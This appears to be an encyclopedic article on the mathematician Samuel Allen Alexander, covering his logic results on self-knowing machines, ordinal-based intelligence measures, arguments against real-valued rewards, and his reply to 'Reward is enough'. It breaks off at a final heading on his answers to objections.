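# Samuel Allen Alexander: from mathematical logic to the theory of universal intelligence

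## Career and early work on machines that know themselves

Samuel Allen Alexander is a mathematician who studies what an idealised intelligent machine could know about itself, and what sort of number could measure its intelligence. He trained in mathematical logic, the branch of mathematics that studies proofs and computer programs. Since 2019 he has written largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system that could do any intellectual task a human can. For at least part of that time he worked at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. He uses a logician's method, defining an ideal machine exactly and then proving what it can and cannot do.

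He is a different person from the philosopher Samuel Alexander (1859–1938), who wrote *Space, Time, and Deity*. The two are easy to confuse in a search, especially because the younger man signed his early papers "Samuel A. Alexander".

### Career

*Samuel Allen Alexander*, his profile in the PhilPeople directory of philosophers, lists publications going back to a 2006 article in the *Rose-Hulman Undergraduate Mathematics Journal* on formulas for computable and non-computable functions. Short notes on paradoxes followed in *The Reasoner* from 2011, and longer papers appeared in *Synthese* and the *Notre Dame Journal of Formal Logic* in 2013. He received his PhD in mathematics from Ohio State University that year with a dissertation called *The Theory of Several Knowing Machines*. His adviser was the logician Timothy J. Carlson, and the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Timothy John Carlson*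 page lists him among Carlson's six students. Alexander's best-known early result is the counterpart of a theorem that Carlson proved in 2000.

By 2019, Alexander was listing the SEC as his affiliation, as in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019). *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) also lists his post, "Quantitative Research Analyst", and his office, the New York Regional Office. These bylines don't show when he joined the SEC or when, if ever, he left.

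The computer-science database csauthors lists at least 16 papers by Alexander between 2019 and 2024. Several are in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, and one appeared at the annual AGI conference each year from 2020 to 2022. His 2019 paper on knowing agents was published through CIFMA, a workshop on cognition attached to a conference on software engineering and formal methods. That conference's workshop volumes include more of his papers from 2020 onwards. He wrote the logic papers discussed below alone. His later co-authors include Marcus Hutter, who helped invent the intelligence measure explained at the end of this section; David Quarel and Len Du, who wrote with both Alexander and Hutter; the AGI researcher Bill Hibbard; and three SEC colleagues, Michael Castaneda, Kevin Compher and Oscar Martinez.

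Alexander also publishes in mathematical biology, mostly on how to define a species within an infinite family tree. In the MaRDI portal's *Samuel A. Alexander* list, this work runs from a 2012 preprint on the species problem to "Specieslike clusters based on identical ancestor points", which the *Journal of Mathematical Biology* published in March 2026.

### Truthfulness or code, but not both

A knowing machine, in Alexander's sense, is a program that runs forever and prints a list of sentences. Saying that the machine "knows" a sentence means only that the sentence appears somewhere on the list. Alexander (2011) opened *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* with the disclaimer "This is not a paper about artificial intelligence or conscious machines." The machine's sentences are in the language of arithmetic with one extra symbol, K, for the machine's own knowledge, so K(1 + 1 = 2) means "I know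 that 1 + 1 = 2".

A machine is truthful (the technical word is *factive*) if every sentence on its list is true. This is easy to satisfy, since a program that prints nothing is truthful. A program that prints every sentence knows everything, including 0 ≠ 0, so it is not truthful. Alexander therefore also requires the machines he studies to know the laws of logic and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. They must know whatever follows from what they know, and know that they have these abilities. No physical computer has the time or memory for this, but the requirements are fairly modest for an ideal reasoner.

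Such a machine might have two further kinds of self-knowledge. It knows its own truthfulness if its list contains K(φ) → φ, "if I know φ, then φ", for every sentence φ. It knows its own code if, for some program number e, its list contains the sentence "I know φ exactly when program e prints φ" for every φ. William Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that no truthful machine has both kinds. The 2011 preprint gives a shortened proof and an example of a machine with each kind.

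Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the quickest way to see the conflict. It states that a consistent system of axioms cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list the axioms and they contain enough arithmetic. Once the machine has its own code, "I know φ" becomes a statement about what a certain program e prints, and this is a statement of arithmetic because numbers can encode programs and their outputs. Suppose the machine also knows that it is truthful. Then it knows "if I know 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since it knows that 0 = 1 is false, it can conclude that it does not know 0 = 1, or in arithmetical terms that program e never prints 0 = 1. But an inconsistent machine that knows every consequence of its knowledge would eventually print 0 = 1. The machine has therefore proved its own consistency. Gödel's theorem rules this out for any consistent machine, and a truthful machine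 must be consistent.

The second theorem carries conditions on how a system reasons about its own proofs. One of them corresponds to the principle "if I know φ, then I know that I know φ", which the 2011 axioms do not include. Alexander instead argued directly from the diagonal lemma, the device that underlies both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. The proof is short enough to give whole:

1. The lemma supplies a sentence φ that arithmetic proves equivalent to "program e never prints φ".
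2. For a machine with code e, φ is then equivalent to "I do not know φ".
3. Suppose φ is false. Then the machine knows φ, and since it is truthful, φ is true. So φ cannot be false, and φ is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use nothing except arithmetic, the machine's code and the machine's truthfulness. The machine knows all of these, so it can go through the same steps, and it prints φ.
5. But φ is true only if program e never prints φ. This is a contradiction.

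Step 3 requires only that the machine *is* truthful, and anyone outside the machine can carry it out. At step 4 the machine must carry out step 3 itself, which requires it to know that it is truthful. Without that knowledge, the argument stops at step 4, and φ is true and provable by an outsider but never appears on the list.

In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) built a machine that knows its own code; *Studia Logica* printed the paper in 2014. The construction has to avoid circularity, because the machine's axioms must mention its program, while its program prints the consequences of those axioms. For each number n, Alexander writes down a set of axioms containing logic, arithmetic, the usual principles of knowledge and the claim "I am program n". Another program prints everything that follows from those axioms, and a computable function f gives that program's number,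 f(n). For a typical n the claim is false, because program n does something unrelated. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that for at least one n the programs n and f(n) print the same list. For that n the claim is true, so the machine knows its own code.

None of the axioms that generate the list mentions truthfulness, which makes it easy to show that the machine is truthful. Each axiom is true of the machine, so each consequence is true as well. The machine cannot prove its own truthfulness, however, because its axioms include the principle about knowing that one knows. Gödel's second theorem therefore applies, and the machine cannot prove even that it will never print 0 = 1.

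Carlson's theorem keeps what this machine gives up. Reinhardt had distinguished two ways for a machine to know that it is a machine, and in symbols they differ only in the order of the first two signs:

∃e K ∀x (Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e)

K ∃e ∀x (Kφ ↔ x ∈ W_e)

Here φ is a formula about a number x, W_e is the set of numbers that program e prints, and ∃e means "there is an e". On the first line, the machine knows which program is the right one, while on the second it knows only that there is a right one. A machine with the first kind of knowledge cannot also know that it is truthful. Reinhardt conjectured that a machine with the second kind can, and Carlson proved it. So a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that it is some program, or it can know exactly which program it is without knowing that it is truthful.

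Of the two possibility results, Carlson's is much harder to prove. His machine has its own truthfulness among its axioms, so one cannot check the axioms one by one and then infer that the machine is truthful, as Alexander does, because checking that axiom already assumes the conclusion. Carlson instead divides knowledge into stages and shows that stages far enough apart agree with one another. He numbers the stages with ordinals, which mark positions in a well-ordered list and continue past all the finite numbers. In *Fast-collapsing theories*, Alexander (2013) proved a weaker version by elementary means. His proof uses ordinals only up to ω·ω, while Carlson's goes up to the far larger ε₀·ω. Alexander's machine no longer knows, in full generality, that its knowledge is closed under deduction, and the principle about knowing that one knows is dropped. His result is broader than Carlson's in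 one respect, because it covers any machine whose knowledge is "generic" in a technical sense. Someone can teach such a machine that it is truthful, and it will remain truthful.

Alexander's other papers from these years treat a machine's ignorance of its own truthfulness as tolerable, and even useful. In *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, Alexander (2012) divided axioms into those a knower thoroughly trusts and those that are true but that the knower may not know. Only conclusions drawn from the trusted axioms count automatically as known. With truthfulness in the second group, a knowledge predicate that would otherwise produce contradictions becomes consistent with arithmetic. In his 2013 *Synthese* paper, he applied the same idea to Fitch's paradox, an argument that seems to lead from "every truth could be known" to "every truth is known", and found that the paradox goes away if the knower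 may be ignorant of its own soundness. This change alone does not resolve the surprise examination paradox, in which students appear to prove that their teacher cannot set an unexpected test; that requires a further change. Alexander also offered his solution to Fitch's paradox only to readers willing to grant that a sound knower may not know it is sound, which a defender of a more demanding idea of knowledge will refuse.

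### No endless chain of trust

A machine that cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness may still know both about another machine. In *Well-foundedness of machine knowers*, a talk to the logic seminar at the University of Illinois Chicago, Alexander (2011) stated a limit on such knowledge. He said that there is no infinite sequence of truthful machines each of which knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, provided the machines understand computable ordinals. His dissertation includes a version of this result, and the 2019 paper on knowing agents proves a stronger one.

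The proof depends on the fact that no sequence of ordinals goes down without end. The ordinals start with 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, then continue with ω, ω + 1 and so on without end. A step down from ω lands on some finite number, from which only finitely many steps down remain. An ordinal is computable if a program can describe it. In the notation Alexander uses, a program describes an ordinal if everything it prints is itself a program that describes an ordinal. The ordinal it describes is the smallest one above all of those. A program that prints nothing describes 0, a program that prints only that program describes 1, and a program that prints a description of every finite number describes ω.

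Suppose that machine A knows the code and the truthfulness of machine B. B's list includes statements of the form "program n describes an ordinal". Using B's code, A can write a program P that prints exactly the programs n for which this statement is on B's list. (A only has to write P and reason about it, not run it.) Because A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything P prints describes an ordinal, and therefore that P does too. This ordinal is larger than every ordinal that B knows a description of, so A's knowledge of ordinals reaches strictly higher than B's. An endless chain of such machines would give an endless descent through the ordinals, which is impossible.

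Alexander later used the height a machine reaches in this way to measure its intelligence, but the theorem about chains does not depend on that measure. The theorem allows infinitely many machines, as long as every downward chain of trust ends. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander reports from the dissertation that there are machines M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, each of which knows the codes of all of them, including its own, and the truthfulness of those with lower numbers. In a group version of Carlson's theorem, each machine also knows its own truthfulness, but knows exact codes only for the machines below it.

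The proviso about ordinals is essential. In *Self-referential theories*, Alexander (2020) restated the results for families of theories that refer to one another, and showed that some endless descending arrangements do exist when the theories' language has no symbol for computable ordinals. The proof is indirect and constructs no example. If no such arrangements existed, one could define which computable orderings have no endless descent using only the language of arithmetic and a notion of arithmetical truth, which is known to be too weak for that definition. The impossibility therefore depends on the machines' mathematical vocabulary and does not follow from trust alone. Alexander replies that an AGI ought to have that vocabulary.

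He has applied these ideas to the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one again, and so on. Suppose each designer works alone, knows its successor's code, and knows that the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. Then the successor's knowledge of ordinals falls short of the designer's, and the line must end. Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, compared this with a principle from Darwin's time, that no line of organisms reproduces asexually forever. The comparison suggests a way around the limit, in which two machines each write half of a third and keep their halves secret, so that neither parent knows the child's full code. He also grants that a successor could be faster than its designer and better at practical problems.

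The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the designer "knows that the successor is truthful". A designer that trusts its successor because the successor has passed many tests does not know this in Alexander's sense, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also does not set a maximum number of generations. A line that starts at ω can drop first to a million or to any other finite number, so it can have any finite length.

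### Reinforcement learning and the Legg–Hutter measure

A knowing machine only prints sentences. Alexander likened it to an intelligent system left in an empty room, without stimulus or reward. The systems in most of his later papers act on their surroundings. They are agents in reinforcement learning (RL), where an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, receives observations and numerical rewards, and learns to collect more reward. For example, a chess program makes a move, sees the opponent's reply and gets a reward of 1 when it wins.

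In Alexander's papers, the agent and the environment are both mathematical functions. The agent takes the history so far (all past actions, observations and rewards) and gives the next action, and the environment takes the history and gives the next observation and reward. If either involves chance, its function gives probabilities. An agent need not learn or want anything, so a function that repeats one action forever counts as an agent, though it usually performs poorly.

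In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this setting to define the intelligence of any agent whatever by a single formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Υ(π), read "upsilon of pi", is the agent's score. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ over their whole interaction. Σ adds up one term for every suitable environment, meaning one that a program can compute and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, so that V always lies between 0 and 1.

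K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment (unrelated to the K for knowledge above). It is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that computes μ in a chosen universal Turing machine, an idealised programming language that can express every computable function. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each additional digit halves it. An environment whose shortest program has 10 digits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program has 20 digits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that collects the full reward in the first and nothing in the second gains about a thousand times as much from the pair as an agent that does the reverse. Legg and Hutter use a set of programs in which none is the beginning of another. This keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

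The weights express a preference for simple explanations, and because the sum covers all environments, an agent that excels at one game and fails everywhere else scores low. Υ is more a definition than a usable test, since no program can compute K(μ) for every μ. Υ also depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Changing the machine alters every K(μ) by at most some fixed number of digits, but a change of 20 digits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million, which can be enough to reverse the order of two agents.

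## The case against measuring reward and intelligence with real numbers

The Legg–Hutter measure scores each agent with a real number, based on rewards that are also real numbers. Since 2019 Alexander has argued that both choices may be mistakes, because the real numbers have a structure that intelligence and goals may lack. He developed his first alternative from his work on knowing machines.

### Measuring a machine by the ordinals it knows

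A machine that knows another machine's code, and knows that the other is truthful, can describe a larger ordinal than any the other can. In 2019 Alexander based a measure on this fact, defining a knowing machine's intelligence as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal it knows a description of. So if A knows B's code and knows that B is truthful, A is more intelligent than B. The converse fails, since A can be more intelligent than B without knowing B's code, and even without knowing everything B knows.

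Alexander chose ordinals because describing ever larger ones takes pattern-matching, creativity and the ability to generalise. Repeatedly adding 1, starting from 0, gives only finite numbers. To reach ω, one has to notice the pattern and write a loop that prints descriptions of all of them. Similar loops give ω·2, ω·3 and so on, and a loop that writes those loops gives ω². Alexander informally conjectured that each new kind of jump takes strictly more intelligence than the one before.

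To apply the measure to a machine that acts in the world, Alexander imagines ordering it to state every fact it knows about programs, ordinals and other machines' knowledge, and then cutting off its senses. In one of his illustrations, the machine may know that ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, is an ordinal because it trusts the mathematics professor who told it so. This exposes a weakness in the measure, because the machine's score rises just as much as if it had worked this out alone. Alexander compares the measure to an IQ test, which also puts people on one scale although intelligence probably has no single scale.

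The 2019 paper also contains the first version of his argument against real numbers. In it, a master machine designs sub-machines forever, each significantly more intelligent than the last but all less intelligent than the master. If "significantly" means by at least one point, real-valued scores make this impossible, because the sub-machines' scores would eventually pass the master's. With ordinals, the sub-machines can score 1, 2, 3 and so on while the master scores ω. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents without scoring them. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that does better in it, and a mathematical device called a free ultrafilter determines which sets of voters form a majority.

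Bill Hibbard had proposed another measure in 2011, based on a guessing game. In each round, a predictor and an evader simultaneously choose 0 or 1, and the predictor tries to match the evader. The predictor learns the evader if it matches every choice from some round on. Hibbard ranked predictors by how fast an evader's running time can grow without preventing them from learning it. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) kept this idea but tried other measures of growth besides Hibbard's, including some that use ordinals. They also proved that no real-valued measure of growth can both rank every function above those it eventually overtakes and give arbitrarily high scores. If f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on scored above 0, 1, 2 and so on, then the function f₀(n) + … + fₙ(n) would outgrow them all, so its score would have to exceed every whole number, which no real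 number can do.

### The Archimedean trap

The real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that enough steps of a fixed positive size pass any bound. This property relies on addition, but songs and mathematical theories can't be added, so in *The Archimedean trap* Alexander restated it using only comparisons. For a fixed positive number r, x is "significantly less" than y if x ≤ y − r. If each number in an infinite sequence is significantly less than the next, the sequence rises by at least nr in n steps, so every real number is significantly less than some member of the sequence.

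The same question makes sense for any collection of things, given a relation ≪ that means "significantly less". The collection is Archimedean if, for every endless sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ x₂ ≪ … and every y, there is some i with y ≪ xᵢ. A function f from the collection to the real numbers *accurately measures* it if there is a single r > 0 such that, for all x and y,

x ≪ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r.

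No such function exists for a non-Archimedean collection. Such a collection contains an infinite sequence x₀ ≪ x₁ ≪ … and an element y that is not significantly less than any xᵢ. If f measured the collection accurately, f(xᵢ) would rise by at least r at each step, so f(y) ≤ f(xᵢ) − r for some i. By the definition, y would then be significantly less than that xᵢ, which contradicts the choice of y.

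Alexander's most solid example is a sequence of mathematical theories. Let x₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each xᵢ₊₁ be xᵢ plus the statement that xᵢ is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, each theory is stronger than the last. Let y be Peano arithmetic plus the statement that all the xᵢ taken together are consistent. Then y is stronger than every xᵢ, but no real-valued score can rise by at least a fixed positive amount at every step and still be higher for y than for every xᵢ. He suggests that musical beauty may have the same structure, and so may pleasure, if John Stuart Mill was right that no quantity of some pleasures makes up for the loss of others.

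Suppose an agent's task is to write a theory and a proof that the theory is consistent, and the agent's reward depends on the theory's strength. Real-valued rewards must misrepresent some of the differences in strength. Alexander argues that an AGI should at least be able to understand and attempt this task, so a method that cannot express the task's rewards will probably not lead to AGI. He responds to the objection that the task is contrived by pointing out that the proof that no program can solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops) also uses contrived programs.

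That reply defends only the claim that real-valued rewards cannot represent every task accurately, which one contrived task is enough to show. The forecast about AGI also depends on the premise that an agent can learn to attempt a task only if its training rewards can represent that task accurately. Alexander does not argue for this premise, and it is doubtful, because logicians came to understand the ladder of theories without being given rewards in proportion to a theory's strength.

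### The fixed gap

The impossibility proof also depends on the fixed gap r. If we require only that stronger theories get higher scores, we can score the ladder by giving xᵢ the value 1 − 1/2ⁱ and y the value 2. Something similar works for any countable ordering, meaning one whose members we can write in a numbered list. We take the members one at a time and give each a number between those of its neighbours among the members already placed. There is always room, because there is another real number between any two. Theories and computer programs are finite texts, so both collections are countable. The method can fail for uncountable collections, such as the growth rates of all functions, but it works for the growth rates of functions that programs can compute.

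Alexander comes closest to a reply in a remark on diminishing returns. If the scores of the xᵢ keep rising but stay below the score of y, they must converge, so the later scores become almost equal and small measurement errors outweigh the differences between them. He speculates that this could help to explain Spearman's law of diminishing returns, the finding that scores on different mental tests correlate less among highly intelligent people. With the scores above, standard 64-bit computer arithmetic rounds the scores of x₅₄ and every later theory to exactly 1. This is a real drawback, but it does not affect a designer who needs only the first fifty theories.

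Another of Alexander's examples, which does not depend on r, answers the objection that a very large reward is as good as an infinite one. An agent has two buttons. The red button gives a reward of 1 every time. The blue button gives an infinite reward, ω, on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th presses and so on, and nothing on the others. No finite number of red presses adds up to ω, so pressing blue until its next reward always yields more than pressing red the same number of times.

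With ω replaced by 1,000,000, an agent that has pressed blue 524,288 times (2¹⁹) must press it another 524,288 times to get the next payment, which averages about 1.9 per press. The payment after that takes a further 1,048,576 presses and averages only about 0.95 per press. Red pays 1 per press, so the agent wrongly switches to red. Many practical learners also discount delayed rewards. An agent that values a reward 1% less for each step of delay would give up on blue after press 1,024.

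A larger reward only postpones the switch, because the waits keep doubling and eventually outweigh any fixed positive rewards. If the designer doubled blue's reward each time as well, the agent would keep pressing blue. Alexander grants this, but objects that such a designer is writing the correct behaviour into the rewards by hand, which is feasible only because the environment is so simple. His objection is reasonable for complicated environments, but he concedes that real-valued rewards can produce the right behaviour here, so the difficulty lies in designing them.

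### When real-valued rewards are enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals real-valued rewards can express. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, where the prizes are histories of what an agent might observe and do. A real-valued reward for each step, together with a discount factor, can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

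1. **Completeness.** Of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. **Continuity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
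5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that experience.

The first four axioms are the classical ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a real-valued utility for whole histories. The fifth makes it possible to split that utility into rewards that depend only on the latest step.

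Alexander's infinite rewards violate continuity. He borrows a medical example from a survey by Christian Wirth and colleagues, in which an agent choosing cancer treatments must avoid the patient's death above all else. If death is infinitely bad, a good treatment with any risk of death is worse than a mediocre safe one, but with no risk it is better. Continuity requires some level of risk at which the two are equal, and here there is none. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show that two numbers are enough for a case like this if the remaining preferences satisfy the usual axioms. The agent first compares the chances of avoiding the disaster, and looks at ordinary reward only to break ties.

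The ladder of theories is less clear-cut. If the task-setter assigns the theories the values 1 − 1/2ⁱ and 2, as above, and judges gambles by their average value, continuity holds. It fails if the task-setter thinks each step up the ladder is worth at least as much as the first, and y is worth more than any xᵢ. Continuity would then require a gamble that yields y with probability p and x₀ otherwise, and is exactly as good as getting x₁ for certain. Since y is worth more than n such steps for every n, p must be below 1/n for every n. That makes p equal to 0 and the gamble just x₀, which is worse than x₁, so no such p exists. The fixed gap is therefore a claim about what the task-setter values, and the strength of the theories does not settle it.

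Some goals may violate other axioms. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question the completeness axiom, because a person may find happiness and justice impossible to compare. Richer numbers would not solve that problem, since any two numbers are comparable in each of the number systems Alexander considers.

### Alexander's remedies

Alexander offers two ways to avoid the problem. The first is preference-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from comparisons between actions or sequences of actions, with no numerical rewards. He says this "nicely side-steps" the problem.

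Common methods for training language models on preferences still turn the comparisons into real numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a real-valued score, then train the language model to score well. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, needs no separate reward model, but it still implicitly assigns each answer a real-valued reward. Both methods usually assume that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, with a 90% chance corresponding to a difference of about 2.2.

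Here the training method creates a fixed gap between rewards. Suppose people preferred each answer in an endless series to the one before it at least 90% of the time, and preferred another answer to every answer in the series, also at least 90% of the time. No real-valued rewards could fit those preferences. Actual training data contain finitely many comparisons, so they never include the whole series.

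Alexander's second remedy is to keep numerical rewards but change the number system. He considers three:

- **Formal Laurent series** are sums such as 5ε⁻¹ − 2 + 3ε, where ε is infinitely small and ε⁻¹ infinitely large. To compare two of them, find the most significant term at which they differ. A reward of −ε⁻¹ for the patient's death would solve the medical example. But the infinities come in levels, ε⁻¹, ε⁻², ε⁻³ and so on, and a sequence that keeps jumping to higher levels eventually passes every Laurent series. Alexander proves a version of this and notes that the strength of theories has no such limit. He judges the system fairly practical for simple environments but probably not enough for AGI.
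- **Hyperreal numbers** come from endless sequences of real numbers. To compare two sequences, let each position vote for the one that is larger there, and let a free ultrafilter decide the election. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can construct one explicitly. Alexander therefore expects hyperreal rewards to be useful, if at all, only for proving general theorems.
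- **Surreal numbers**, which John Conway discovered while studying games such as Go, include all the well-known extensions of the real numbers. They come in stages numbered by ordinals. Alexander calls them, or a computable part of them, the most promising option, but hesitates to call them practical, since all but the simplest would need elaborate symbolic machinery.

An agent could presumably understand surreal-number rewards from stage α only if it understood the ordinal α, and no computable agent understands every computable ordinal. Alexander takes this as further support for measuring intelligence by ordinals, as his 2019 measure does.

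### Later work with Arthur Paul Pedersen

Alexander developed these ideas further with Arthur Paul Pedersen of the City University of New York. In their 2024 paper *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence*, they looked for agents that the Legg–Hutter measure fails to distinguish. Their "Garden of Eden" environment gives a reward of 1 at the start and takes it back the first time the agent performs a forbidden action. One agent performs that action with probability 1% on every turn, and another with probability 99%. Their chances of still having the reward after n turns are 0.99ⁿ and 0.01ⁿ, respectively. Both tend to 0, so both agents have an expected total reward of 0 over infinitely many turns.

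The full measure also counts every other environment, so Alexander and Pedersen chose a universal Turing machine for which the others cancel out. On that machine, every other environment is as complex as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. The two agents ignore their rewards, so they lose in the mirror image whatever they gain in the original. Only the Garden differs in complexity from its mirror image, with 1 digit against 2. Each agent's score is then (1/2 − 1/4) times its expected total in the Garden, which is 0 for both.

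Their hyperreal version of the measure keeps the expected total after each turn, while the original keeps only the limit. Since 0.99ⁿ is larger than 0.01ⁿ from the first turn on, the more careful agent scores higher, by an infinitely small amount.

The example is weaker evidence against the real numbers than the paper's title suggests. After 100 turns, the careful agent has a 37% chance of still having the reward, and the careless one almost certainly does not have it. Real numbers can express that difference, which disappears only in the limit. Alexander and Pedersen acknowledge that discounting later rewards would restore it, but note that Legg and Hutter had reasons not to discount. Alexander and Pedersen also accept that their universal machine is contrived, and only conjecture that more familiar ones produce similar cases.

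Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, strengthen the mathematical basis for utilities beyond the real numbers. Roughly, a person's preferences between gambles are coherent if no finite combination of trades the person would accept leaves that person worse off. Expected utility can represent coherent preferences that cover every gamble in a suitably rich collection, provided the utilities may come from a number system that extends the reals. Power series in an infinitely small ε always suffice, and the Laurent series of 2020 are the special case in which every exponent is a whole number. The theorem does not assume continuity, so it allows infinitely bad outcomes. It shows that utilities beyond the reals make mathematical sense, but it does not address reinforcement learning or show how an agent could learn from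 them.

### The forecast in 2026

In 2020, Alexander predicted that traditional reinforcement learning will "probably" not yield AGI, and he set no date. As of late 2026, developers train the leading language models partly by reinforcement learning with real-valued rewards. These models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. The language models can also explain the ladder of theories and attempt to extend it, which is all Alexander required of an AGI in that example.

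Alexander argued that real-valued rewards are themselves the obstacle to AGI, because an AGI must be able to attempt tasks that such rewards cannot represent. Systems trained partly on such rewards now attempt those tasks, which counts against his argument. The forecast could still be defended by denying that these systems are AGI, or by pointing out that they first learn from large amounts of text, so reinforcement learning is only part of their training.

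## The reply to "Reward is enough" and the tests of self-reflection

After objecting to real-valued rewards, Alexander asked in a later paper whether rewards would lead an agent to every ability that people have. He was replying to "Reward is enough", by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, who all worked at the AI company DeepMind.

### Can reward lead agents to design agents?

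In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that every ability we associate with intelligence helps an agent to maximise reward. A squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry still has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and bluff other squirrels about them. Nobody has to reward perception, planning or memory separately, because the squirrel can't eat well without them. Silver and his colleagues conjectured that a powerful RL agent in a rich enough environment would, in practice, become generally intelligent, which would make RL a complete path to AGI. They offered no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need.

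Their article discusses knowledge, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander reads the conjecture as an induction from these six abilities to all the others. He tests it on a seventh, the ability to design RL agents. Human researchers have some of this ability, so an AGI should have it too. If RL is a path to AGI, then reward must be able to lead RL agents to design RL agents.

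Alexander uses "design" to mean writing the code of a new agent, much as one might write a poem. An agent that changes its own behaviour through training has not designed a new agent, just as a reader who learns from a book becomes, in a sense, a different human being but has not designed one.

Alexander combines this question with another, whether humans can design good enough RL agents in the first place. The answers give four cases:

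| | Humans can design good enough RL agents | Humans cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **RL agents can learn to design RL agents** | Strong evidence for the conjecture | RL is not a practical path to AGI, at least for humans |
| **RL agents cannot learn this** | RL cannot lead to AGI | RL is not a practical path to AGI, at least for humans |

Alexander argues that the conjecture is not established until someone shows that RL can produce this ability. He does not say which case is real or argue that RL must fail. In the version on the workshop's website, he adds that it is not trivial that RL can do so. He also suggests that sceptics, who wrongly said that computers would never master chess and then Go, would find it easier to defend the claim that "Computers will never master designing RL agents". He does not defend that claim himself.

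The new ability also creates a regress. Once RL agents can learn chess, an AGI built by RL should be able to design agents that learn chess. It should then be able to design agents that design agents that learn chess, and so on. This list of abilities is endless, so they can't all be checked one at a time.

If the human world were literally an RL environment and people were RL agents in it, reward would already have produced human intelligence, which would be a quick argument that reward is enough. Alexander thinks this picture is at best an approximation, like Newtonian physics. Silver and his co-authors count an agent's body as part of its environment, so if people are RL agents, each person must be something other than a body. It is also unclear when the reward arrives. The punishment for touching a hot stove might come at the fingertip, when the signal reaches the brain, or after the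 brain has processed it.

### An environment that pays for good designs

Alexander describes one environment that might break the regress. It rewards a "parent" agent for writing "child" agents, and it repeats the same round forever:

1. The environment generates a pseudo-random number k.
2. It tells the parent to spend k keystrokes writing a child and a mathematical proof that the child is an agent.
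3. It scores the child with a function f, which takes an agent's code and returns a number. If the parent has not written an agent and a proof, the score is −1.
4. It gives the parent that score as a reward.

In his illustration, the parent types gibberish for many rounds and loses a point each time. Then, with k = 107, it happens to write an agent that always takes action 0, along with a proof that constant functions don't get stuck in infinite loops. The parent earns 0.000000000013 points for this and gradually learns to do better.

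The fixed number of keystrokes stops the parent from earning more by writing many trivial children. Suppose that 10 keystrokes are enough for a child with a score of 1, that any better child takes at least 100, and that no child scores above 2. If the parent could choose the length of each child, it could earn 10 points in 100 keystrokes by typing the trivial child ten times, but at most 2 by writing a better one. When the environment sets k, every child takes the same number of keystrokes, so the parent can earn more only by writing children with higher scores.

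The proof prevents the environment from getting stuck in an endless computation. The function f might run the child on a set of benchmarks, and if the child's code looked like an agent but looped forever on one of them, the environment would never finish the round. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting problem, implies that no program can recognise all such code. A program can check a proof, however, so Alexander requires the parent to supply one. The drawback is that the parent also loses a point for a genuine agent if it cannot fit a proof into k keystrokes.

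Everything else depends on f, because the parent learns to write bad agents if f gives them high scores. No program can compute the Legg–Hutter measure, but Legg and Joel Veness have published a computable approximation, and Alexander suggests trying that or a similar measure. He would then run standard learning algorithms such as DQN and PPO in the environment and see whether they produce good children. He writes that children better than their parents might even mark "the beginning of the singularity", but he is sceptical that this would happen and does not say why. He also complains that Silver and his co-authors propose no measure of their own, which leaves it unclear what they mean by a "sufficiently powerful" agent.

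Even a good f would not fully break the regress. As Alexander notes, f has to average over many environments, so an agent with a high score may still do badly in this particular one. A parent could therefore learn to write children that score well but are poor at designing agents. A parent that starts with no knowledge could also wait an impossibly long time for its first positive reward. Although many texts would earn one, a parent typing at random on 30 keys would produce any particular text of 100 keystrokes about once in 10¹⁴⁸ attempts.

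### His answers to objections

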